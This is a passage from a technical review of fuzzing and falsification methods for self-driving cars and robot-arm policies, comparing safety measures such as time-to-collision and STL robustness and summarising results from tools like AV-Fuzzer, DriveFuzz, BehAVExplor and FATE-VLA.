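TTC also fails at intersections when the prediction treats vehicles as points. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each at 10 m/s, and one will reach the crossing point 0.2 seconds before the other. The two points are never in the same place at once, so TTC is infinite. But real cars are more than 4 metres long, and the first has moved only 2 metres past the crossing point when the second arrives, so they crash. Two-dimensional TTC avoids this problem by predicting the outlines of both vehicles and finding when they first overlap. Salah and colleagues cite work by Li and others,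 who found that the one-dimensional value can be off by roughly 20% even for critical values below 1.5 seconds.

### How well the measures predict crashes

Low TTC values, such as half a second, are only loosely linked to actual crashes. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no consensus on how dangerous a TTC between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is, and many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. The strength of the correlation with crash counts varies with the location, threshold and study design. The paper concludes that these measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which studies hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on road segments, describes a continuing debate over whether near misses and crashes are different kinds of event.

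A fuzzer mainly needs TTC to rank seeds so that it can choose which to mutate next. A seed with a TTC of 0.8 seconds only has to be more promising than one with a TTC of 2 seconds. Even a loose relationship between TTC and crashes can help, provided that small changes which lower TTC tend to lead towards a crash. But TTC can mislead the search if near misses and crashes have different causes. For example, an aggressive planner might constantly pass close to other cars without ever hitting one, while its only real fault is failing to recognise a parked trailer.

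One way to estimate a crash rate is extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous values observed and extends it to the point of collision. Salah and colleagues describe studies by Anis and others that applied this method to two-dimensional TTC values recorded by automated cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The calculation relies on near misses that occurred in ordinary driving. Applying it directly to the near misses in a fuzzer's queue would exaggerate the risk, because the fuzzer is designed to find them.

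None of the reviews recommends one measure for all traffic. Salah and colleagues recommend one-dimensional TTC for cars following one another, two-dimensional TTC for crossing and turning, and PET for crossings and pedestrians. Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several measures at urban intersections, and *HERMES* reports that the evidence increasingly favours combinations over a single threshold.

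### Turning a written requirement into a margin

TTC and its relatives apply to road users who might collide. A tester may also want a car to stay below a speed limit or a robot to keep a bowl level. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It comes with a recipe for turning any such requirement into a signed number called robustness. A positive value is the margin by which the run satisfied the requirement, and a negative value is the margin by which it broke it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, give rules that amount to these:

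| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| quantity f is at least 0 | the value of f |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A | the lowest value of A over the period |
| A at some point | the highest value of A over the period |

For "always more than 2 metres away", the quantity is the distance minus 2, and "always" takes its lowest value:

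ρ = min over t of (distance(t) − 2)

If the distances during a run are 6, 3.5, 2.4 and 5 metres, then ρ is 0.4. If the closest approach is 1.7 metres, ρ is −0.3 and the run has failed. The same formula provides both the oracle (the sign of ρ) and the graded measure (its size). This method needs quantities that vary by degrees, which simulators readily provide but software agents mostly don't.

Combining requirements by taking the smallest margin can distort the measure when the margins are in different units. Suppose a robot must stay more than 2 metres from a person and keep its contact forces below 140 newtons. If a run clears the distance limit by 0.4 metres and the force limit by 30 newtons, the score is 0.4, and the force has no influence until it comes within 0.4 newtons of its limit. Dividing each margin by a typical range for that quantity makes the margins comparable, but someone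 has to choose the ranges.

### Falsification

Falsification is the search for an input that makes robustness negative. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a simulated car that has an automatic transmission. The requirement is that speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, so

ρ = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

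An input is the driver's use of the pedals over 50 seconds. The tool describes it with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and joins them into continuous signals. It simulates the drive, computes ρ and passes the result to an optimiser, which generates ten new numbers. The loop ends when ρ falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so ρ is about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2 and the second input is a counterexample. The oracle would have returned only a pass and a fail, without showing that the first drive came within half a unit of the limit.

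Sheikhi and Bak compared Coverage Explorer with Breach and S-TaLiRo, two well-known falsification tools. Most such tools treat the simulator as a black box and use optimisers that don't need derivatives. The nested min and max operations in the STL rules give ρ sharp corners and many local minima, which would hinder gradient-based methods.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier samples with their robustness, and the output values at the moment that determined the score. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, it typically succeeded with its first simulation. Robustness scores played no part in those first-try successes, because the model hadn't yet received one. It did have names such as "throttle"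 and "speed", and anyone who knows what a throttle does would also try full throttle first.

A search that only lowers ρ can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer even though a failure exists elsewhere. For example, the fuzzer may find a scenario in which the car passes a parked van with half a metre to spare. Moving the van in either direction makes the car slow down and leave more room, so the score stops improving, while the fault is in left turns, which the fuzzer has barely tried. Rewarding new behaviour encourages the search to try other scenarios. Sheikhi and Bak argue that coverage-guided testing avoids local minima because it explores the entire state space, but the earlier arithmetic on grid cells shows that this is too optimistic for a robot arm with twelve state variables.

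Thibeault, Khandait and colleagues (2023), in *Search Based Testing for Code Coverage and Falsification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined code coverage with falsification by turning coverage into a robustness value of its own. They report that the method covered a system's operating modes more efficiently than uniform random sampling, and that it improved falsification when the failures lay in a small subset of the system's states.

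### What the minimum leaves out

The "always" operator takes the lowest value over the run, so a single instant determines the score. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains that the tool S-TaLiRo returns this critical time and the condition that came closest to failing, along with the robustness value. This helps the search focus on the worst moment, but the score doesn't reflect the rest of the run.

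*SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) describes a T-junction where this matters. A red car goes straight on while a white car turns left across its path. The red car brakes, and the two come within 5 metres of each other. A moment later a green car completes a right turn in front of the red car, which brakes again and comes within 7 metres of it. All three then drive on without a collision.

A fuzzer that scores the run by its minimum distance records 5 metres, the same score it would give if the red car had come near only the white one. If a mutation then brings the green car from 7 metres to 5.5, the minimum is still 5, so the fuzzer registers no progress. It could discard that seed even if one more small change would cause a collision with the green car.

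According to Yang and Zhou, DriveFuzz and Doppel, two fuzzers for self-driving software, use the minimum distance in this way, alongside other quantities. DriveFuzz also counts hard braking, which would distinguish this run, with its two stops at the junction, from a run with only one. But the count doesn't include where or when the braking happened.

SimADFuzz instead feeds the whole sequence of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings into a neural network, trained on 1,000 short simulated scenarios, that estimates the probability of a violation. In three hours of testing, the full tool found 24 distinct violations, while a version with random selection and random mutation found 14. The full tool also used a second predictor, based on the shape of the road, and a different way of mutating vehicles, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the sequence model. SimADFuzz still uses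 minimum distance as one of its objectives. A learned score is harder for testers to check than a distance in metres, and it may be wrong about situations unlike its training scenarios.

Averaging over time is a simpler remedy. Akazaki and Hasuo extended STL with operators that average robustness over an interval instead of taking only the extreme value. Their example is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Under the ordinary rules, opening after 1 millisecond and after 9.99 milliseconds get the same score. If the signal is 1 once the airbag is open, the averaged score for opening at time t is (10 − t)/10, so the early airbag scores 0.9 and the late one 0.001. Because the score falls as the airbag opens later, a search can detect the slowdown long before the airbag misses the deadline. For a certain class of benchmarks, searching with the averaged score was sometimes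 several times faster than with the ordinary score, and in some cases it found a failure that the ordinary search missed.

An average can hide a short, severe danger among many safe seconds, so it isn't always better than a minimum. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say in general which way of aggregating over time is best, and call for experiments that compare the options.

### Margins for robot arms

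Time-to-collision is often a poor measure of danger for a robot arm on a fixed base, because the task requires the gripper to touch things. Testers need other quantities, which Mensah and Kress-Gazit extract from simulators with their tool SPECOLA. They used it on several vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

Distance to the goal is the most obvious graded measure. In one task, the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. In the first run, the policy left the pudding just inside the edge and succeeded by 0.056 millimetres. In the second, a different policy left it in nearly the same place and failed by 14.9 millimetres. In the third, the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead and failed by 448.5 millimetres. The second and third runs count equally as failures in the success rate. The first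 run is the most valuable to a fuzzer because almost any mutation could turn it into a failure, although that failure might not worry anyone.

The same problem appeared in a task with two mugs and two plates. A policy called π0.5 failed five of 50 runs because a mug's centre was not within 30 millimetres of the plate's centre. All five missed the limit by less than 4 millimetres, with both mugs resting on their plates. A fuzzer that minimises this margin would quickly collect many such "failures" just outside the limit, so the threshold has to be chosen as carefully as the search method.

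Contact force is closer to a measure of harm. Mensah and Kress-Gazit set a limit of 140 newtons, following a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. In a task that involved switching on a stove, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 runs but exceeded the limit in 47 of them, each time while a finger pressed the button. Most of these were brief peaks. The researchers then wrote a second requirement that the force stay below 280 newtons and return below 140 within half a second. Only 12 of the 50 runs broke it.

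A score based on the goal would have missed these forces because the robot completed the task. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks safety rules during manipulation, found that the most capable of seven policies were often the least safe per opportunity, and that some runs reached the goal through unsafe behaviour. A fuzzer looking for harm therefore needs a margin for each safety rule as well as one for the task.

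Tilt is a useful measure for objects that have to stay upright. In a bowl-stacking task, the limit was 45 degrees for each bowl and 7 degrees for the lowest one. Under the 45-degree limit, a tilt of 40 degrees leaves a margin of 5, so the search can recognize that the bowl nearly tipped over. The task also required the arms to return to their starting positions, and looking at each margin separately revealed failures that the overall score hid. The benchmark gave a score of 15 both to a run in which the bowls were upright but the arms hadn't returned and to one in which the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

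These margins also depend on when they are measured. The researchers reran 47 successful two-mug runs by another policy and let it continue for one second after the benchmark recorded success. The goal held for the whole second in only 16 runs. In one run, the robot touched the mug to the plate without letting go, then lifted the mug 26.5 millimetres. Requiring the goal to hold throughout the last second makes the margin depend on the mug staying in place.

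Like the infinite TTC of the two cars at equal speed, contact force doesn't show how close a near miss was. If the arm misses a lamp, the force on the lamp is zero whether the elbow passes 1 centimetre away or 50. Both runs have the full margin of 140 newtons, so the fuzzer can't use force to rank them by how close they came to an accident. Distance can guide the search until contact, and force can then grade how bad the contact is. Someone still has to list which contacts count as accidents, because a distance margin applied to every object would also penalise the robot for reaching towards the stove button it was told to press.

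## Combining the two signals in driving simulators

A driving fuzzer can combine coverage with a graded measure by keeping a scenario if the car did something new or came closer to failing. MDPFuzz does this with rarity and reward. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) applies the same rule to Apollo, where a run counts as closer to failing if the car came closer than it did in the run of the scenario's parent, the seed that the fuzzer mutated to make it.

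### The algorithm step by step

A fuzzer built on this rule works as follows:

1. Encode a scenario as a list of numbers and choices, such as the starting positions, speeds and manoeuvres of the other vehicles.
2. Reject it if it is impossible or unfair, for instance because two vehicles overlap at the start.
3. Simulate the drive with the system under test in control, and record everyone's positions and speeds.
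4. Apply the oracle. If the car hit something or broke a rule, save the scenario as a failure and go to step 7.
5. Otherwise, compute the graded measure and find the coverage cell that the run belongs to.
6. Keep the scenario as a seed if the cell is new or the run was more dangerous than its parent's. Otherwise discard it.
7. Pick a seed, mutate it and return to step 2.

In step 6, the fuzzer compares each mutation's danger with its parent's, not with that of the worst run so far. A seed kept for novelty is often quite safe, and its first mutations may still be safer than the worst run. If mutations had to be more dangerous than that run to be kept, the fuzzer would discard gradual progress in newly found regions.

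Cheng and colleagues' fuzzer saves failing scenarios but doesn't mutate them further, so it doesn't spend hours on small variations of a crash it has already found.

### A cut-in over five rounds

All the numbers in this example are invented. A car cuts in ahead of the car under test and then holds a steady, lower speed. The scenario has two parameters, the gap between the cars at the moment of the cut-in and the difference in their speeds.

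The car under test normally starts braking after one second, at up to 6 m/s². If the other car is at least 7 m/s slower, the car under test overtakes instead, which takes three seconds. Its one fault is that, for two seconds after deciding to overtake, it doesn't check whether there is enough room.

The fuzzer rejects scenarios that a reasonable driver couldn't survive. If the speed difference is d, the gap shrinks by d metres during a one-second reaction and by d²/(2 × 6) metres during braking, so a valid scenario needs

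gap > d + d²/12

The graded measure is the lowest time to collision (TTC) while the two cars share a lane. Each run falls into one of six coverage cells, depending on how hard the car braked (not at all, gently or hard) and whether it crossed the lane line.

| Round | Parent | Gap | Speed difference | Lowest TTC | What the car did | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 40 m | 5 m/s | 7.0 s | braked gently | seed A |
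| 1 | A | 25 m | 5 m/s | 4.0 s | braked gently | keep as B for danger |
| 2 | B | 10 m | 12 m/s | not run | not run | reject, since 24 m is needed |
| 3 | B | 60 m | 8 m/s | 4.5 s | overtook without braking | keep as C for novelty |
| 4 | C | 32 m | 8 m/s | 2.0 s | began to overtake, then braked hard | keep as D for both |
| 5 | D | 20 m | 8 m/s | 0 s | hit the other car | save as a failure |

Seed B repeats A's behaviour, so the fuzzer keeps it only for its lower time to collision (TTC). Seed C is slightly safer than its parent B, but the fuzzer keeps it because the car overtakes for the first time. In round 5, the car checks for room after two seconds, when 4 metres are left. It needs 5.3 metres to brake from a closing speed of 8 m/s, so it crashes. A driver who braked after one second would have needed only 13.3 of the initial 20 metres, so this collision is the system's fault.

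If the fuzzer had only shortened the gap from B, it would have reached the rejection limit of 7.1 metres without a crash, because at a speed difference of 5 m/s the car never tries to overtake. A search guided by danger alone could still have found the fault by raising the speed difference, and with only two parameters it probably would have. Real scenarios have dozens of parameters, so such a search is much less likely to change the right one by luck.

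### Searching mainly for danger

AV-Fuzzer, by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, measures danger by comparing the room a car has with the room it needs:

safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance

The safe distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and the stopping distance is how far it travels under comfortable braking. The safety potential is the safe distance minus the stopping distance. Suppose comfortable braking is 4 m/s². A car at 20 m/s then needs 50 metres to stop, so with 30 metres of free road its safety potential is −20 metres. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 metres, so its safety potential is 17.5 metres. The fuzzer calculates the safety potential four times per simulated second and scores each scenario by the lowest value.

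The stopping distance depends on the car's own speed, not the closing speed. So if the safe distance is the gap to the car ahead, the measure detects tailgating even when both cars travel at the same speed and TTC is infinite.

AV-Fuzzer searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and creates new ones from those that score well. Each scenario is a schedule of manoeuvres for the other cars, such as slowing down or changing lane. One operation replaces a single manoeuvre, and another swaps a car between two scenarios. When AV-Fuzzer finds a very dangerous scenario, it pauses the main search and tries close variants at twice the usual mutation rate.

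If the score stops improving, AV-Fuzzer restarts. It generates 1,000 random schedules and picks those whose planned paths differ most from everything it has tried. This requires no simulation, but it measures only how new the inputs are. The car under test may still react the same way to two very different schedules.

Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer on Apollo for ten hours each on a simulated freeway and city street. It found 13 violations. A reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error which manoeuvres cause trouble, found five, and random schedules found one. Each simulation took 3.6 minutes, so each method had time for roughly 330 runs.

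The 13 violations fell into five types. Another 180 hours of fuzzing produced 46 more violations but no new types. The random method found only one type in 200 hours. Comparing types, five to one, is fairer than comparing violations, 13 to one, because many of the 13 are variants of each other.

DriveFuzz uses a broader idea of danger. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, took it from accident statistics and from insurers who charge by driving style. When a run ends without a violation, DriveFuzz scores it as

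score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/md)

Oversteer means that the car turns more sharply than its steering demands, and understeer means that it turns less sharply. The variable md is the closest distance to another road user, and c is a weight that the tester sets. Lower scores mean worse driving.

DriveFuzz counts these events frame by frame. In a simulation with 20 frames per second, one second of hard braking lowers the score by 20, while cutting the closest distance from 2 metres to 1 lowers it by c/2. Unless c is large, the search will favour rough driving over near misses.

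In each fuzzing cycle, DriveFuzz adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch to the scenario, or changes the weather, and tries several versions. It keeps the lowest-scoring version for the next cycle, so the scenario becomes harder until the car fails or the fuzzer reaches its limit and takes a new starting scenario. The score doesn't reward novelty, so variety comes from the 40 starting scenarios and the range of things DriveFuzz can change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search can settle in a local optimum and miss bugs that don't affect the score.

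DriveFuzz also examined whether code coverage could have guided the search. In its tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, code coverage levelled off at about 32%, but the car continued to collide and speed in new situations.

In about a week, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them previously unknown. Eighteen were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simpler driver that comes with the CARLA simulator), and three in CARLA itself. For example, Autoware stopped permanently at the bottom of a steep hill because it mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it hit vehicles when turning into another lane. It also treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green.

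DriveFuzz's wide choice of scenarios and detailed oracles may explain much of its success in finding the 34 bugs. To measure the effect of the feedback score, Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware for six hours with it and six hours without it, three times each. DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours with feedback, nearly twice the 10 it found without. The 19 came from only three bugs, one of which had already appeared in the starting scenario. The experiment doesn't show that the feedback uncovered more bugs.

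Kim and colleagues also argue, based on AV-Fuzzer's source code and not a trial, that it would miss 26 of their 34 bugs. The argument is convincing for one Behavior Agent bug, in which the car slips on a wet patch, spins its wheels and shoots forward when it regains grip. No other vehicle is involved, so a search that only brings vehicles closer together would not be guided toward this bug.

### Adding behavioural novelty

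BehAVExplor applies the two-signal rule from the start of this section, and its main contribution is a way to tell when a car has behaved differently. It records the car's motion every tenth of a second and slides a one-second window along the recording. For each window, it computes eight statistics of every quantity, including the mean, the variance and the average change. A clustering algorithm sorts all the windows into ten groups of similar motion, for instance steady driving or a sharp turn. A run then becomes a string of group labels, and the distance between two runs is

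distance = (labels that differ + difference in length) / length of the longer run

Suppose one run has 10 labels and another has 12, and three of the first 10 differ. The distance is (3 + 2)/12, or 0.42. BehAVExplor treats a run as new if its distance from every stored run exceeds 0.4, so these two are just far enough apart. The distance includes the difference in length because a car stuck behind a slow van may go through the same motions as one on an open road but take longer.

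In one of the test situations, BehAVExplor found ten distinct violations when it used one-second windows, eight when it used 1.5-second windows, and five when it used single moments instead of windows.

BehAVExplor measures danger by adding the car's closest distance to another vehicle, its closest distance to a line it mustn't cross, and a term that falls as the car stops further from its destination. A lower total means a more dangerous run. The drawback of adding the terms is that passing a metre nearer to a kerb can be offset by staying a metre further from a truck.

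Cheng and colleagues noticed that seeds kept for novelty are often harmless and can crowd out the dangerous ones. They therefore give each seed an energy that sets how often the fuzzer picks it. The energy rises when the seed's mutations cause a failure or come closer to causing one, and drops a little each time the fuzzer picks the seed. Low-energy seeds get large changes, such as new routes for other vehicles, while high-energy seeds get small adjustments to positions and speeds.

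The researchers tested Apollo in four situations: going straight over a junction, turning left, following a lane and changing lanes. Each method ran for 12 hours per situation, five times over. The researchers then sorted the violations by hand into distinct kinds, according to what the car did and why. The averages per 12-hour run are:

| Method | All violations | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|
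| BehAVExplor | 60.9 | 7.2 |
| BehAVExplor without novelty | 70.4 | 4.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 39.2 | 5.4 |
| Random mutation | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| SAMOTA | 23.3 | 3.5 |

(The published total for BehAVExplor in the lane-changing situation is ten higher than the sum of its parts. The table uses the parts.)

The second row is the best evidence in these papers for combining the signals. Without the novelty signal, the fuzzer found more than twice as many violations as random mutation but slightly fewer distinct ones, because it had found a few ways to make Apollo fail and kept repeating them. Adding the novelty signal lowered the total somewhat but raised the number of distinct violations by nearly 60%, a result that a team would prefer if it had to diagnose every failure.

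Across all runs, BehAVExplor found 16 kinds of violation, AV-Fuzzer 12, random mutation 10 and SAMOTA 8. SAMOTA, which predicts outcomes with surrogate models, spent nearly half its time on work other than simulation, and the researchers had to adapt it to a different simulator.

Nearly two-thirds of the violations BehAVExplor found were failures to reach the destination, for example because Apollo stayed behind a slow vehicle and ran out of time. BehAVExplor's lead was much smaller for collisions alone: it averaged 8.7, against 6.7 for AV-Fuzzer and 5.6 for random mutation. The team bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so the results concern its prediction and planning.

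### Drivers that are learned end to end

Apollo and Autoware divide driving among separate modules, many of them hand-written. An end-to-end system uses a learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Yang and colleagues tested SimADFuzz on one such system, InterFuser, which came second on a public leaderboard for simulated driving.

SimADFuzz keeps its objectives separate instead of adding them up. It uses its two learned predictors, the closest distance and the number of distinct violations so far. It favours scenarios that no other scenario matches or beats on every objective. It also prefers scenarios whose scores differ from the others', which preserves some variety.

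The mutation step is meant to keep traffic near the car under test. SimADFuzz replaces vehicles that travelled less than 10 metres in total or kept moving away from the car. After three hours, it had placed 35 vehicles within 50 metres of the car, compared with 23 when it mutated vehicles at random.

In six hours per fuzzer, all starting from the same scenarios, the results were:

| Fuzzer | Distinct violations | Share of map points visited |
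|---|---|---|
| SimADFuzz | 35 | 61% |
| TM-Fuzzer | 26 | 25% |
| DriveFuzz | 18 | 14% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 3 | 3% |

TM-Fuzzer adds and removes vehicles around the car while the simulation is running. Of SimADFuzz's 35 violations, four were collisions, 20 were solid-line crossings and 11 were cases in which the car got stuck. None of the fuzzers found InterFuser speeding or running a red light, probably because its settings limit it to 5 m/s and make it cautious at traffic lights.

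Judging by the map column, part of SimADFuzz's lead may come simply from covering more of the map. Two violations count as distinct here if they happen more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart, so the same mistake at two junctions counts twice. A fuzzer that sends the car across more of the map will collect more repeats. AV-Fuzzer never changes the car's route, which puts it at a severe disadvantage under this definition. SimADFuzz visited about 2.5 times as much of the map as TM-Fuzzer but found only 1.3 times as many violations. BehAVExplor's hand-sorted categories take longer to produce but are closer to a count of separate faults.

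AV-Fuzzer's results show how much such rankings depend on the set-up. In its designers' own trial, it found 13 violations and random testing found one. In BehAVExplor's trial, it found barely more distinct violations than random mutation, and in SimADFuzz's it came last by a wide margin. The trials differed in the system under test, the traffic, the oracle and the definition of a distinct violation.

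In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen addressed this by giving five fuzzers the same starting scenarios and violation detectors. They ran AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, SAMOTA, TM-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz for more than 500 hours in total. They tested InterFuser, Autoware and LMDrive, an end-to-end driver built on a large language model that takes instructions in words. The five fuzzers didn't include SimADFuzz, the researchers' own tool, so the evidence for its lead over the others still comes from the earlier experiment.

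The number of violations a fuzzer found could change with the set of starting scenarios, even when the sets were generated on the same map. If a fuzzer is tested on only one set, its rank may therefore depend on that set. The researchers also found that the tools' original oracles disagreed. DriveFuzz's code counts a car as stuck after 20 seconds, ScenarioFuzz's after 30 and TM-Fuzzer's after 60. If a car waits 40 seconds for a pedestrian who won't move, DriveFuzz and ScenarioFuzz report a violation but TM-Fuzzer doesn't.

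Of the two coverage measures tested, the share of map points visited was a useful addition to the violation count. Code coverage didn't separate good fuzzers from bad ones, even on Autoware, which has a lot of ordinary code. All five fuzzers had similar code coverage, possibly because none of them tries to reach new code.

### Who is to blame for a collision

A search that rewards dangerous situations will make other vehicles drive recklessly, because the surest way to cause a collision is to steer one car into another. If another vehicle rams the car under test at a red light, the oracle records a collision, but the developers have nothing to fix. The four fuzzers handle such collisions differently, which affects their violation counts.

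AV-Fuzzer counts the car under test as at fault if it doesn't keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or doesn't yield to a vehicle with the right of way. Even so, fault is debatable in one of its five types of failure, in which a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down, and Apollo brakes too late. Li and colleagues argue that a human driver would have recognised the manoeuvre early and made room, and they cite a similar accident involving a real automated car in California. Many people would put at least half the blame on the driver who cut in.

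DriveFuzz tries to exclude unfair scenarios before the simulation starts. Vehicles and pedestrians must begin a few metres apart, and by default vehicles are limited to 20 miles per hour and pedestrians to 6. Pedestrians can't wait at the kerb and then jump out at the last moment. These limits rule out most unfair scenarios, but a vehicle can still drive blindly in a straight line into the car under test.

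In four of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found, Autoware or Behavior Agent detected a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind and did nothing to avoid it. Kim and colleagues classify this as a missing feature. It would be good for a car to swerve or speed up to escape, but few courts would blame a driver who didn't. Two of these four bugs are also among the three that caused the 19 misbehaviours in the feedback experiment, so some of the failures that the feedback helped to find were collisions that another driver caused.

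BehAVExplor counts any contact with another vehicle as a violation and leaves the cause to be determined by the people who sort the results. SimADFuzz also relied on manual inspection of each collision. In one, InterFuser hit a pedestrian jaywalking at night. It had detected a moving object, then lost track of it and never braked. The paper concludes that InterFuser and the pedestrian were both partly responsible, which seems right, but an automatic oracle that returns only pass or fail can't represent shared responsibility.

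Doppel avoids the problem by having copies of the system under test drive all the other cars, so the system is at fault whichever car causes a collision. But the traffic contains no human-style drivers, so if the system never cuts in aggressively, the tests will miss weaknesses that appear only when someone does.

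## Finding failures in learned robot policies

Driving fuzzers mostly change the traffic around the car. A robot arm at a table usually has no traffic around it, so testers change the objects, the camera view and the instruction. The policies in this section are vision-language-action models (VLAs). At each step, a VLA outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper, plus a command to open or close it. The run ends when the task succeeds or the robot reaches the step limit.

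### What a test can vary

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, built one of the earliest testing frameworks for these models. It assembles a scene from ten settings:

| Part of the scene | Settings |
|---|---|
| Target object | type, position, orientation |
| Other objects | number, type, position, orientation |
| Lighting | brightness |
| Camera | position, orientation |

The researchers varied the wording separately by asking a language model for ten paraphrases of each standard instruction, such as "pick up [object]". Two of the researchers checked that every paraphrase kept the meaning.

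Several limits keep the scenes reasonable. The generator rejects tasks the robot couldn't be expected to do, such as balancing an apple on a ball, and in the main experiment it kept objects at least 15 centimetres apart. The camera moves at most 5 centimetres and turns at most 5 degrees about each axis, so the whole scene stays in view. Brightness ranges from one twentieth to twenty times the normal level, and the researchers confirmed that people could still recognise the images at both extremes.

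### Random scenes and weak policies

VLATest is a fuzzing framework in the broad sense, but it uses no guidance. It generates scenes at random, rejects infeasible or duplicate ones, and does not use the results of earlier runs.

Wang and colleagues measured coverage afterwards as the share of desk positions that the target objects had occupied. Ten pick-up scenes covered 9% of the desk, 100 covered 64%, and 1,000 covered all of it. They conclude that their scenes were sufficient, but under this measure a scene with one object and a scene with four count as the same if the target is in the same spot, so full coverage can leave most combinations untested.

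The tests covered seven models, released between December 2022 and June 2024, on 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks. On average, the models succeeded in 12.8% of runs when picking up an object, 6.0% when moving one object near another, 1.2% when putting one object on top of another, and 0.5% when putting one object inside another. The highest success rate on any task was 34.4%, by a version of Google's RT-1 on picking up an object.

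When 87% of random scenes already end in failure, a guided search has little to improve on. The study is more useful for showing which changes hurt:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Four other objects instead of none (pick-up task) | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| Objects absent from the training data (pick-up task) | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrased instruction (pick-up task) | 12.8% | 8.6% |
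| Brighter or darker light (only runs that had passed) | 100% | 61.3% |
| Camera moved slightly (only runs that had passed) | 100% | 34.0% |

For the last two rows, Wang and colleagues reran 1,434 scenes that a model had passed once. Some of those passes may have been lucky, so a second run could fail even with nothing changed. But luck can't explain most of the camera result. In the task of moving one object near another, 403 of 423 successful runs succeeded again under different lighting, so they were mostly repeatable, but only 114 succeeded again after the camera moved.

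Many failures came from picking the wrong object. The model RT-1-X lifted a Pepsi can when it stood alone, but picked up a 7 Up can when 7 Up and Red Bull cans were nearby. Across the study, distractors that looked like the target didn't cause significantly more trouble than ones that didn't, so confusion between similar objects doesn't fully explain the failures.

### Spreading the tests out

Newer policies succeed more often, which gives a search something to do. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested four of them on picking up a single object. They began with adaptive random testing, an older technique that spreads tests across the range of possible inputs. For each new test, it works as follows:

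1. Draw a fixed number of candidate scenes at random.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest scene already run.
3. Run the candidate for which that distance is greatest.

As a formula, with c for a candidate and s for a scene already run:

next test = the c that maximises min over s of distance(c, s)

Suppose only the object's position along a one-metre desk matters, and earlier tests placed it at 10 and 50 centimetres. Three candidates at 15, 28 and 90 centimetres are 5, 18 and 40 centimetres from their nearest earlier test, so the method runs the one at 90. It chooses the most distant candidate because failures tend to cluster. If the robot succeeded at 10 centimetres, it will probably succeed at 15 too, so the tester would learn little from trying it.

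FATE-VLA describes a scene as a list of numbers representing the object's type (one of seven, including an apple, a spoon and a sponge), position and orientation. It compares scenes by the straight-line distance between their lists, so the scale of each number matters. If a tester numbered the objects from 1 to 7, replacing one object with any other would add more distance than moving it between opposite corners of the work area, and position would hardly count.

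Adaptive random testing chooses each scene before the robot has moved, so it looks for new inputs rather than new behaviour, as AV-Fuzzer does when it restarts its search.

### Learning where a policy fails

FATE-VLA adds a surrogate model that predicts whether the policy will fail in a new scene. The better version is a random forest of 150 decision trees. Each tree checks a series of simple conditions, such as whether the object is a spoon and whether it lies in the left half of the work area. The forest combines the trees' outputs into an estimated probability of failure. The tool starts training the forest once the tests have produced at least one success and one failure, and retrains it after every run.

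The predicted probability can rank two scenes that the robot has never tried, which the simulator's success flag can't do, so it takes the place of a graded measure such as time-to-collision. However, it doesn't measure danger, because the only information it uses from earlier runs is whether each one passed, not how close the gripper came to dropping the object.

Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the prediction with diversity. The first sorts the candidates by distance from earlier tests and runs the most distant one that the surrogate expects to fail. If it expects none to fail, it runs the most distant candidate. The second gives each candidate a score:

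score = α × predicted probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance

α = min(0.85, i/N)

Here i is the number of the current test and N is the planned total. The tool first rescales the distances to run from 0 for the closest candidate to 1 for the most distant. At the start, α is close to 0 and the search favours unfamiliar scenes. At test 100 of 200, the two terms have equal weight. From test 170 onwards, α stays at 0.85, so diversity always has some weight.

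For example, scene A might have a predicted failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while scene B has 0.3 and 0.9. At test 20, α is 0.1, so A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.84, and the tool runs B. At test 170, A scores about 0.80 and B scores 0.39, so the tool would run A. A's score first exceeds B's at test 108.

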